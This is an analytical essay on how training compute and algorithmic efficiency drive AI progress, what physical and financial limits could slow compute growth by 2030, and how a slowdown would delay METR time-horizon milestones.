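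In some fields, researchers can compare the effects of hardware and algorithms directly. Ho and colleagues describe an experiment with SAT solvers, programs that solve logical puzzles. Solvers from 2019 running on hardware from around 1999 solved about as many puzzles as solvers from the early 2000s running on 2019 hardware, so better algorithms and better hardware had mattered about equally. The equivalent experiment for language models would be to train a 2012 design with the compute of a frontier run, which would be very expensive and probably produce a poor model.

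### Compute at the frontier, efficiency below it

The most detailed recent study compares many models from the same few years. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured performance with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and adjusted the scores for random guessing. They then fitted this equation:

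log(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀ C + period + developer + residual

Here y is a model's score as a fraction, and C is its training compute. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which can keep rising as the score approaches 100%. The period term captures progress that all developers share, the developer term captures what one company does better than others (the "secret sauce" of the title), and the residual captures whatever is specific to a single model.

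The fitted β is 0.79, so ten times as much compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.2, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%. Dividing any other effect by β converts it into an equivalent amount of compute:

compute factor = 10^(effect / β)

Between the first and last of the study's three periods, progress shared across developers added 0.69 to the log-odds, equivalent to using 7.5 times as much compute. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of each unit of compute, and Microsoft and Nvidia got about 61 times as much. Even after adjusting for developer and period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

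Compute explained only about a third of the variation in scores across all 809 models, but the result is quite different for the best models. Mertens and colleagues compared the top scorer of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with that of the last, GPT-4.5. They also compared the smallest models from major developers that scored at least 15%, Google's Flan-UL2 and, later, Nvidia's Minitron 4B.

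| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Best model | Smallest model scoring at least 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

By their figures, the best model's training compute grew about 5,000-fold, which accounts for more than the whole improvement. The compute needed to reach the modest fixed score fell 50-fold, with shared progress and the developers' own techniques contributing about equally. Including small developers raises that reduction to about 8,000-fold.

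Part of this contrast comes from how the two comparisons work. When the score is fixed, any fall in the compute needed to reach it counts as a gain in efficiency, whereas the best score can rise through more compute or greater efficiency. But developers below the frontier also have advantages. They can test changes many times on small models, and they can distil a stronger model, as Nvidia did to make Minitron. (The 50-fold saving excludes the larger model's compute.) Developers at the frontier have no stronger model to distil, so their progress depends more on scale.

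Mertens and colleagues say that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. This is compute's share of the level of each top score, which was 77% for Llama 2 and 88% for GPT-4.5. The share depends on where one starts counting compute, because the logarithm of compute has no natural zero. The published coefficients give both percentages if the count starts at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, but 62% and 84% if it starts at 10²¹. The changes in the table don't depend on the starting point.

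### How firm the frontier result is

They do depend on two uncertain compute figures. The study puts GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times the estimate for Grok 4. Epoch AI's hardware estimates for GPT-4.5 imply far less, between 9 × 10²⁵ and 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's parameter count or the amount of text it was trained on, so Mertens and colleagues relied on the *Models Table*, a public catalogue that lists the model at 5.4 trillion parameters. The catalogue counts all the parameters in mixture-of-experts models, not just the active ones, so the 6ND rule overestimates their training compute. Alan D. Thompson, who maintains the catalogue, notes that total and active parameters can differ by an order of magnitude. He estimates token counts for closed models by starting from an assumed ratio of tokens to parameters.

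Under Epoch AI's range, compute grew roughly 110- to 880-fold from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5. At the study's value of β, that growth accounts for 1.6 to 2.3 of the 2.5-point rise. Compute is still the largest contributor, and GPT-4.5 looks less inefficient for its size.

Llama 2 is also a low starting point. It came out in July 2023, four months after GPT-4, which used about 26 times as much compute by Epoch AI's estimate. Compute grew only about 4- to 33-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. With shared progress worth 7.5-fold, compute would account for 42 to 63% of the combined gain.

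Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the catalogue's closed models, which made DeepSeek-V3 the final top scorer, and again found that scaling contributed most. But they put V3's compute at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and V3 is not on Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. If V3 used less than 10²⁵ FLOP, its compute was at most 13 times Llama 2's, which would explain about half of the 1.8-point rise in log-odds between the two models' scores.

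Extra compute may also help large models less. Among the 61 larger models from major developers, β falls to 0.47, while shared progress adds 0.80 to the log-odds. By the same conversion, shared progress is equivalent to about a 51-fold increase in compute, rather than 7.5-fold. The sample is small, and the 51-fold figure is probably too high because errors in the compute figures would make β look lower than it is, though the estimate does come from the models closest to the frontier.

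Results on a second benchmark, of difficult mathematics problems, were similar to those on MMLU-Pro. Compute accounted for 75% of the top score in the first period and 73% in the last. Shared progress raised efficiency 11-fold. Efficiency also differed by up to 186-fold between models from the same developer, perhaps because some developers trained specifically for mathematics.

Neither test provides much evidence about reasoning models. Mertens and colleagues left out ten of them, including o1, because their data didn't cover the compute these models use while answering. Including them lowered the estimated contribution of scale to frontier progress, though scale remained the largest factor. The data also end in March 2025, five months before GPT-5 overtook GPT-4.5 with less training compute. The same equation would give compute a negative contribution to that improvement.

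Compute was probably the largest single factor in the best scores up to early 2025, but a share of 80 to 90% is too high to rely on.

### Why no single share exists

Better compute figures would narrow these ranges but would not produce one true share. When two inputs multiply, no part of the output comes from only one of them, just as no part of a rectangle's area comes from its length alone. Logarithms and Shapley averages are reasonable conventions for dividing the credit.

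Multiplying compute by algorithmic efficiency is also a simplification. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that a given percentage increase in efficiency raises capability as much as the same increase in training compute only if efficiency gains are equally large at every scale. If the gains grow with scale, the usual estimates capture the effect of more compute but not of better methods. Separating the two effects would require measuring efficiency at several levels of compute.

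In the example from Gundlach and colleagues, only compute grows after the switch to Transformers. It grows 4.1-fold a year, which raises efficiency, measured against LSTMs, 1.63-fold a year. The logarithmic calculation therefore attributes 26% of the yearly growth to better methods, although nobody finds a better method in any of those years. That 26% depends on both the growth in compute and the earlier switch to Transformers, so it can't be credited to either one alone.

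Mertens and colleagues looked for this effect by letting β change between periods. It rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, as expected if newer methods made better use of scale, but the difference was smaller than its standard error. Their data therefore don't show whether the advantage was constant or growing.

Compute and methods also influence each other's growth. Part of what the equations treat as shared progress comes from compute used for experiments. The Transformer, in turn, may have made it possible to use far more compute productively. Ho and colleagues credit it with about 20% of the algorithmic gains over nine years, but note that this share could be too low if it had that effect. Some of the gains they attribute to scale would then be due to the Transformer.

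### Past shares and the effect of a halt

For the same reason, a halt in compute growth could remove a larger share of progress than compute contributed in the past. Suppose that compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, so that compute's share of growth, measured in logarithms, is 59%. If methods would have improved just as fast without more compute, a halt leaves threefold growth a year and removes that 59%. If half of the efficiency gain depends on growing compute, only 1.7-fold growth remains and the loss is 80%, and if all of it does, the loss is 100%.

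The historical growth rates are the same in all three cases, so they can't show which one is right. Mertens and colleagues expect frontier progress to slow significantly if compute growth does. This is plausible, but their data contain no period in which compute stopped growing while research continued. The loss could also be smaller than 59% if developers moved money and staff from larger training runs to research on better methods, and that research succeeded.

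## What could slow the growth of compute

Compute has kept growing because each year developers have obtained more chips, electricity and money, and have made more chips work together on a single model. In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated the largest training run that each physical constraint would allow by 2030.

| Constraint | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) | Effect at the limit |
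|---|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | Developers have to spread the run over several sites |
| Electricity across the US | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | Growth waits for power plants and grid connections |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | Growth falls to that of chip output |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | Extra compute adds less capability |
| Delays inside the run | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | Extra chips no longer speed up training |

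Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 400 times the size of Grok 4's, would probably be feasible by 2030. That would continue the trend it used, in which training compute grows fourfold each year. It expected electricity to be the first limit and chips the second. Latency within the training run is the only constraint discussed here that could stop growth entirely, but it would also take effect last.

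So far, the largest training runs have stayed fairly close to this forecast. When the study was done, the largest run had used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Fourfold annual growth would have raised that to about 2 × 10²⁶ by July 2025, when Grok 4 was well above the trend at 5 × 10²⁶. The trend would have reached about 10²⁷ by November 2026, and no known run is that large.

### Electricity

An H100 chip draws 700 watts, or about 1,700 with its share of the cooling, networking and other equipment. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 16,000 of them, which required 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is about 5,000 times as large, but the 2024 study projected that chips would become four times as energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic would double efficiency again, and runs would last three times as long. Together these changes cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or 6 gigawatts (GW).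 A later forecast by Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI, reproduced on the Longterm Wiki, gives 4 to 16 GW for the largest runs in 2030.

The study projected that by 2030 single sites would reach 1 to 5 GW, and all AI data centres in the US would total 30 GW. If one company had a third of the 30 GW and used 80% of its share for a single training run, the run would get about 8 GW. The 80% may be too high, because Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* estimates that the current split between training, experiments and inference is roughly equal. With that split, the run would get only about 3 GW.

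Construction is ahead of the forecast. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* projects that US AI data centres will need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027, so the 30 GW may come more than two years early. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The largest sites are now close to 1 GW, and if that growth continues, one would pass 5 GW in late 2028.

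A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, though Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years. Colossus 2, Microsoft's Fayetteville site, Meta's Prometheus and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene were due to reach a gigawatt between February and July 2026. In November, Epoch AI still described the largest sites as approaching a gigawatt, so some of these dates have probably slipped.

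The power grid expands more slowly than data centres do. A new transmission line takes about ten years in the US, and new power plants have recently waited five years on average for a grid connection. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* reports that the operator of the main Texas grid forecasts a shortfall in summer 2028, and that PJM, which operates the largest US grid, could not buy enough future generating capacity in 2025 to cover projected demand. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* treats electricity as the tightest constraint on US computing capacity.

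Developers can bypass the grid by generating their own power. Levitt and Giuffre, in *Navigating US data center energy demand*, expect demand to exceed grid supply but still be met, because buyers will pay extra to get power quickly. They can afford to because a gas plant without carbon capture costs about $900 per kilowatt to build, compared with about $17,000 for the H100s that a kilowatt runs. But Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up* reports that the wait for large transformers has grown from months to years and that gas turbines are even harder to get.

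Local disputes can add to the delay. When Amazon sought 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant beside its Pennsylvania data centre, two utilities tried to limit it to 300 megawatts, arguing that the deal avoided shared grid costs. States and counties can also cause delays by pausing permits, though developers may be able to build elsewhere. All these obstacles delay growth but don't cap it, since the US has added power capacity quickly before, building an average of 25 gigawatts of gas plants a year between 2000 and 2010.

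### Chips and memory

Making an AI chip takes three main steps. A factory prints processors on silicon wafers, memory makers produce stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and a packaging plant joins the two. A shortage at any step limits the number of finished chips.

Packaging and memory limited the production of AI chips in 2024. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, needed only about 5% of its capacity on the relevant production process to make the two million H100s projected for that year. It was expanding its packaging capacity from about 14,500 wafers a month to 34,000, and planned to increase it by 60% a year until 2026. An analyst firm expected memory output to grow 45% a year. Based on such figures, Epoch AI projected that the number of AI chips would grow 30 to 100% a year.

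A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 20 million H100-equivalents. If one laboratory could get a fifth of the world's supply, that supply would have to reach 100 million. Buyers had bought about 20 million by the end of 2025, roughly two thirds of them in that year. If yearly sales keep growing 2.5-fold, the total will pass 100 million in 2027. That growth rate matches the trend in spending, since the largest cloud companies raise their capital spending by about 70% a year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing as the year before (1.7 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5).

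Demand for compute has grown even faster than supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens the world's chips can process grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand for tokens grows about tenfold. Rental prices for AI chips rose around 30% in the first months of 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that Anthropic's paying customers were running into usage limits and outages because the company didn't have enough capacity.

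Memory may become the tightest part of the supply chain. *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, an unofficial summary of the views of SemiAnalysis's Dylan Patel, predicts a severe memory shortage and argues that memory and processors, not US power, will limit AI by 2030. The summary is weak evidence, but a shortage is plausible because much of the growth in high-bandwidth memory in 2024 came from converting production lines that had made ordinary memory. Manufacturers can convert those lines only once, and after that they have to build new ones.

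Wafer supply is a more distant limit. The 2024 study expected leading-edge wafer output to grow 5 to 20% a year. If the silicon used for AI chips doubled every year from 5% of capacity in 2024, and capacity grew 20% a year, AI chips would use all of the capacity by about 2030. The number of AI chips could then grow only as fast as TSMC and its competitors built new factories.

### Communication between chips

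More chips help only if they can share the work of training one model. In each batch of training, the chips process a few million tokens, combine their corrections to the model's parameters, and update the parameters before the next batch begins. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) models how far developers can divide this work.

Different chips can handle different tokens, layers, experts or slices of a layer. But adding chips shrinks the block of matrix multiplication each one gets. Halving the sides of a block cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data only to a quarter, so the chip has to move twice as much data for each calculation. To keep an H100 from waiting for its memory, blocks have to be about 900 numbers on each side. Links between servers are slower than memory, so they require even larger blocks.

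Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that in a three-month training run on H100s, utilization starts to fall noticeably at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP for mixture-of-experts models. Training compute would reach the lower figure in late 2027 if it grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, or in mid-2029 if it grew 2.5-fold a year.

Developers could train larger models beyond that point, but less efficiently. When the speed of the links between chips is the bottleneck, ten times as many chips do about five times as much work. The absolute limit comes from latency, the minimum delay before a chip can finish even a tiny multiplication and pass on the result.

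Suppose a model has 100 layers, each with two multiplications that must happen in sequence. Every batch passes forwards and backwards through the layers, which makes 400 steps. At 9 microseconds per step, a batch takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, however many chips there are. Three months then allows about 2.2 billion batches. With 4 million tokens per batch, the model can train on 8.8 × 10¹⁵ tokens, enough for 440 trillion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. By the 6ND rule, that takes 2.3 × 10³¹ FLOP. Training compute would reach this level in early 2032 if it grew fivefold a year, and around 2037 if it grew 2.5-fold a year.

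Bigger batches would raise the limit, but they stop being useful at some point. Each batch gives an estimate of how the parameters should change, and extra tokens help only until that estimate is precise enough. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use this formula:

improvement per batch = maximum improvement / (1 + noise scale / batch size)

A batch equal to the noise scale gives half the maximum improvement. Doubling the batch raises this to two thirds, so twice the compute brings only a third more progress. The noise scale grows as models improve, but researchers disagree about how fast. If batches can grow as quickly as DeepSeek reported in 2024, utilization falls at 3 × 10³³ FLOP instead of 2 × 10²⁸. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider that assumption optimistic.

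Better hardware would help less. Connecting all the chips at the speed of the links within a server would raise the threshold to 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and also cutting latency tenfold would raise it to 5 × 10³¹. These figures are rough because the simplified formula depends on the square of the ratio of batch size to number of layers, so a threefold error in that ratio changes the result ninefold.

The model also assumes that chips never fail and that the network performs as specified, but real clusters run into trouble sooner than it predicts. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports that communication became the main bottleneck in training Apertus, a Swiss open model. After engineers combined many small exchanges into fewer large ones and made other changes, 4,096 chips ran at about 80% scaling efficiency. Gopalan and Ali (2026), in *When Scaling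 Fails*, found that identical models and software can scale very differently on differently designed networks. Engineers can fix many such problems, so these problems suggest delays and extra costs rather than a lower absolute limit.

Spreading a training run across the country adds little difficulty. Combining the corrections around an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre adds 110 milliseconds per batch, which still allows about 240 million batches in 300 days. Bandwidth matters more. With one of today's network switches at each site, exchanging the corrections for a 16-trillion-parameter model would take about five seconds and limit the run to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. With the bandwidth Epoch AI expected by 2030, the limit would be 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Adding fibre is cheap compared with buying the chips.

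### Money

The 2024 study covered what was technically possible, but not whether anyone would pay for it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt of AI data centre capacity can cost up to $50 billion, according to The Information. At that price, the 6 GW needed for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would cost up to $300 billion.

Spending has so far kept pace with the growth of compute. The large cloud companies' capital spending rose from $140.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Investment in computing infrastructure has risen from 0.7% to 1.4% of US output. But Epoch AI projected in June that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, the companies would have to draw on savings, borrow or find new investors to keep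 increasing their spending.

The leading laboratories are growing faster than their suppliers. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025 and planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. It expects its data centre capacity to rise from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 to "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, slightly slower than the threefold annual growth of the previous two years. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI.

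Revenue pays for part of the spending on compute. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the first constraint on frontier developers, but The Information calls capital the main bottleneck. Both could be right, since investors may fund a fast-growing AI developer more readily than the smaller companies that build and rent out data centres.

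The next tenfold increase in the computing capacity added each year will be much harder to finance. Epoch AI considers $1 trillion a plausible figure for the world's AI capital spending in 2027, almost 1% of world output. If the capacity added each year kept growing 2.5-fold annually, the tenfold increase would take two and a half years. Chips would become 2.7 times as cost-effective in that time, so yearly spending would have to reach about $3.7 trillion. If it grew fourfold annually, chips would have less time to improve, and yearly spending would have to reach $5.2 trillion, or about 5% of world output. If chips stopped improving, yearly spending would have to reach $10 trillion.

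Investors might put trillions of dollars into compute if AI could do much of the work that people do now. The world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year, so capturing a small part of that would repay the investment. Without such returns, spending will probably level off, which would slow the growth of compute sharply but not end it.

### Why longer lead times slow growth

Willing investors still have to wait for things to get built. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, argued that the wait gets longer as projects get bigger. They estimated these lead times, measured from planning a model to releasing it:

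| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 0.5 years |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

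Investors don't know how much money a much larger model will make, so they are likely to expand in stages and wait for the results of one stage before paying for the next. Longer stages would slow the growth of compute even if investors remained willing to increase it tenfold at every stage. Compute would grow 3.2-fold a year with two-year stages, 2.2-fold with three-year stages, and only 1.7-fold with stages of four and a half years.

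Edelman and Ho guess that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time, though they also mention eight months and consider four months plausible. They estimate that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, or around 2035 if each tenfold increase adds a year. Training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for one or two years after growth in total compute slows, because laboratories could use a larger share of their chips for them.

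The argument is weaker if investors don't wait for a product. Good benchmark results or early revenue might persuade them to order the next data centre before the last one opens. Builders can also work faster. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. A laboratory can also rent capacity that someone else has already built. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Anthropic got a very large data centre without waiting for construction, but the deal didn't add to the world's supply of compute.

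The predicted slowdown had not appeared by late 2026. OpenAI planned to triple its spending that year, well above the 2.2-fold growth that Edelman and Ho started from. But data centres that opened in 2026 depended on decisions made one to three years earlier, and chip makers could still supply them without spending the hundreds of billions that new leading-edge factories would require. Growth later in the decade will be a better test of the prediction.

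Growth at the largest sites already shows signs of slowing. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. If the record for computing capacity at one site kept doubling every seven months from Colossus 2's 1.5 million, it would reach about 6 million by then. Another company could still build a larger site, but construction takes about two years, so most sites that could be larger by January 2028 should already be under way.

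### Regulation, export controls and pauses

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published after the 2024 study, also finds that current growth could continue to 2030. It lists tight regulation, a change in investors' mood, and shortages of chips and energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

Export controls slow the growth of compute in some countries without changing what the hardware can do. The US restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, where Huawei makes its own. Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Such controls may hardly affect the world's largest training runs, because the chips that Chinese companies can't buy go to other customers.

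Laboratories can also choose to pause training, for example over safety concerns. This delays the next large run, but chip factories and construction sites keep working. A laboratory that resumed after a year could therefore start with a much larger run than the one it had postponed, unless it or its investors had cancelled chip orders because of the pause.

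## How slower compute growth would change the pace of progress

Slower compute growth would slow AI progress in two ways. New AI models would be trained with less compute than if the earlier trend had continued, and researchers would have less compute for the experiments that lead to better methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) combines both effects in a model of METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI systems can complete. In this model, horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, so halving compute growth would also halve horizon growth.

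### From compute to time horizons

The model has two equations:

Y = F(AC)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−b) × E^λ

Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, so AC is effective compute. The function F, whose shape is not yet specified, converts effective compute into a time horizon. The second equation, standard in the economics of research, gives the speed at which A improves, where E is experiment compute. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help, and b sets how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. Both are positive.

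Write g(X) for the growth rate of a quantity X, measured as the yearly change in its natural logarithm. Effective compute then grows at g(A) + g(C). If a 1% increase in effective compute raises the horizon by γ per cent, the first equation becomes

g(Y) = γ × (g(A) + g(C))

Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency:

g(A) ∝ E^λ / A^b

If E^λ grows faster than A^b, this fraction rises and efficiency improves faster, until A^b catches up. If A^b grows faster, the fraction falls. The growth rate therefore settles where the two keep pace, which means λ × g(E) = b × g(A), or

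g(A) = (λ/b) × g(E)

Now suppose that training compute and experiment compute both grow at the same rate g. Putting the last result into the equation for the horizon gives

g(Y) = γ × (1 + λ/b) × g

Horizon growth is then a fixed multiple of compute growth, as long as γ doesn't change. Horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ hasn't changed. At OpenAI the two rates were nearly equal, so the multiple was close to one.

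A slowdown in compute growth would take full effect gradually, because algorithmic efficiency gains would take time to slow to their new rate. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that this adjustment has a half-life of months at the current rate of compute growth. If better methods and larger training runs contribute about equally, halving compute growth would remove a quarter of the original horizon growth at once and another quarter as research slows. In practice, the time developers need to train and release models would add further delays.

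### What the model leaves out

The second equation leaves out researchers because Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiment compute alone drives algorithmic progress. They do so partly because they find it plausible that compute is the main bottleneck and partly because it simplifies the mathematics. This assumption largely determines the result. If methods kept improving at the old pace regardless of compute, halving compute growth would slow the growth of horizons by only about a quarter. The assumption also excludes a self-reinforcing cycle in which AI systems improve their own software without more chips, and Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this exclusion is contestable.

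The model also omits inference compute, even though letting an AI think for longer can lengthen its time horizon. Its first equation counts only training compute, and its OpenAI data cover only training and experiments. This simplification was reasonable for GPT-3 but is a poor one for reasoning models.

### The check on Llama and Qwen

If γ is constant, a graph of log horizon against log training compute should be a straight line for models trained with the same methods. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families in which models of different sizes share nearly the same methods and data. They estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores. For Llama they also ran METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

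They then fitted lines to 30 data points, using one shared slope and a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation left after accounting for those levels. The largest models fell somewhat below the line, perhaps because all three Llama models trained on the same text. The smallest had about 2,000 training tokens per parameter and the largest about 40. This ratio probably varied less among the models in METR's data.

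To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to calculate each model's loss and replaced its actual compute with the least compute that could have reached that loss. R² rose to 0.949. The estimated slope, γ, is about 0.454, so ten times as much effective compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long.

This supports the first equation over about four orders of magnitude of compute, though in only two model families. It provides no evidence for the second. Models within a family share methods, so comparing them can't show whether more experiments lead to better methods.

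The slope also gives an estimate of algorithmic progress. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold a year, and with γ at 0.454, that requires a 14-fold yearly increase in effective compute. If training compute grew fourfold a year, the remaining 3.4-fold must have come from better methods and data. Using METR's horizons and Epoch AI's compute estimates, Whitfill and colleagues got 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 37. The estimate is very sensitive to the slope. In the simplified calculation above, a slope of 0.5 would give 2.7-fold and 0.4 would give 4.9-fold.

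### The forecasts

To forecast dates with the model, Whitfill and colleagues had to project future compute. They estimated OpenAI's spending on research and training compute from 2018 to 2025 from its tax filings and Epoch AI data, then converted dollars into FLOP using rough assumptions about chips, prices and utilization. For later years, they used OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, reported by The Information in September 2025. They assumed that spending would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate after 2030, and that FLOP per dollar would keep rising at its historical rate. In the resulting forecast, compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards, because of a slowdown in spending growth rather than in chip technology.

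On this path, AI systems reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

A slowdown would delay the 80% milestone more than the 50% milestone because the 80% milestone is further away when the slowdown begins. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Closing that gap would take 3.4 doublings, or two years at seven months per doubling. If horizon growth fell to a third of its old rate, a milestone due one year after the slowdown began would arrive two years late, and one due three years after it began would arrive six years late.

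Whitfill and colleagues present the scenario mainly as an illustration. Its dates are already outdated because OpenAI has since raised its compute plans, but the method works for any path of compute.

### Researchers, diminishing returns and reallocation

Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which algorithmic progress depends on researchers as well as experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−b) × (E^(1−α) × L^α)^λ

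L is the amount of research labour and α is its weight. With estimates for OpenAI of about 0.67 for α and 0.95 for λ/b, and staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

That is a surprisingly small difference, given that labour has two thirds of the weight. The reason is that staff numbers grow slowly. With compute growing fivefold a year, the growth rate of effective compute is

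(1 + 0.95 × 0.33) × ln 5 + 0.95 × 0.67 × ln 1.6 = 2.11 + 0.30 = 2.41

Halving compute growth halves only the 2.11 term, which lowers the total by 44%, to 1.36. Whitfill and colleagues add that companies short of money for chips would probably hire more slowly too. If labour growth also halved, the loss would again be 50%.

Diminishing returns have a larger effect. The largest Llama and Qwen models stayed slightly below the fitted line even after the correction, which could mean that γ falls as compute rises. When Whitfill and colleagues let it fall, R² rose to 0.972 and the delays lengthened. The delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50% reliability grew from two years in the main version to seven. If γ rose with compute, the delays would be shorter than in the main version. The data weakly favour falling returns, but a 0.023 rise in R² from only two model families is weak evidence for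 an additional five years of delay.

Developers can soften a slowdown for a while by moving compute from experiments to training. Suppose a laboratory's total compute grows only 2.2-fold a year but it keeps its training runs growing fivefold, which Epoch AI considers possible for one or two years. If training starts with 10 of 100 units of compute, after a year it uses 50 of 220, and compute for experiments has grown from 90 units to 170, or 1.9-fold. If the model gives training and experiments equal weight, horizons would grow 30% more slowly that year than if both had grown fivefold, compared with 51% more slowly without the reallocation. In the second year, horizons would grow 40% more slowly even with the reallocation, and in the third, training would need more compute than the laboratory has.

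### How long each kind of slowdown would delay month-long tasks

The same proportionality gives a rough estimate of how much a slowdown would delay progress. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, which discusses METR's data, counts one month of work as 167 hours and compares it to a new employee's first project. Suppose the best model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, or two working days. Reaching a one-month horizon would take log₂(167/16) = 3.4 doublings. At the recent doubling time of about four months, this would take about 14 months. If growth halves, each doubling would take eight months, and the total would be about 27 months.

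The table assumes that the four-month doubling time holds when compute grows fivefold a year, and that a slowdown takes full effect immediately. The last column uses the version that includes researchers, whose number keeps growing 1.6-fold a year.

| What happens to compute | Compute growth per year | Doubling time | From 16 to 167 hours | With researchers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trend continues | 5× | 4 months | 14 months | 14 months |
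| Chips stop improving | 3.5× | 5.1 months | 17 months | 17 months |
| Compute grows only as fast as chip sales | 2.5× | 7 months | 24 months | 22 months |
| The growth rate halves | 2.2× | 8 months | 27 months | 24 months |
| Spending stops growing | 1.43× | 18 months | 61 months | 42 months |

If chips stopped improving, AI would become able to do month-long tasks about four months later than it otherwise would, and if spending on compute stopped growing, the delay would be about four years. The 42 months in the last row is probably too optimistic, because a company that had stopped increasing its compute budget would be unlikely to keep hiring at the same pace.

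The doubling time matters more than the starting point. If today's horizon is off by a factor of two, the date moves by one doubling, but a doubling time of seven months instead of four makes every figure in the table 1.75 times as long. Kwa and colleagues made the same point about extrapolating horizons in general. They also expected limits on compute to slow horizon growth only somewhat, because developers would partly compensate by investing more in algorithms. This is a smaller slowdown than one proportional to the slowdown in compute growth, and it implies that more spending can speed up algorithmic progress even when developers can't buy as much compute.

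### Faster horizon growth after 2024

If horizon growth is a fixed multiple of compute growth, as in the model, it should speed up only when compute growth does. Later data can test this prediction.

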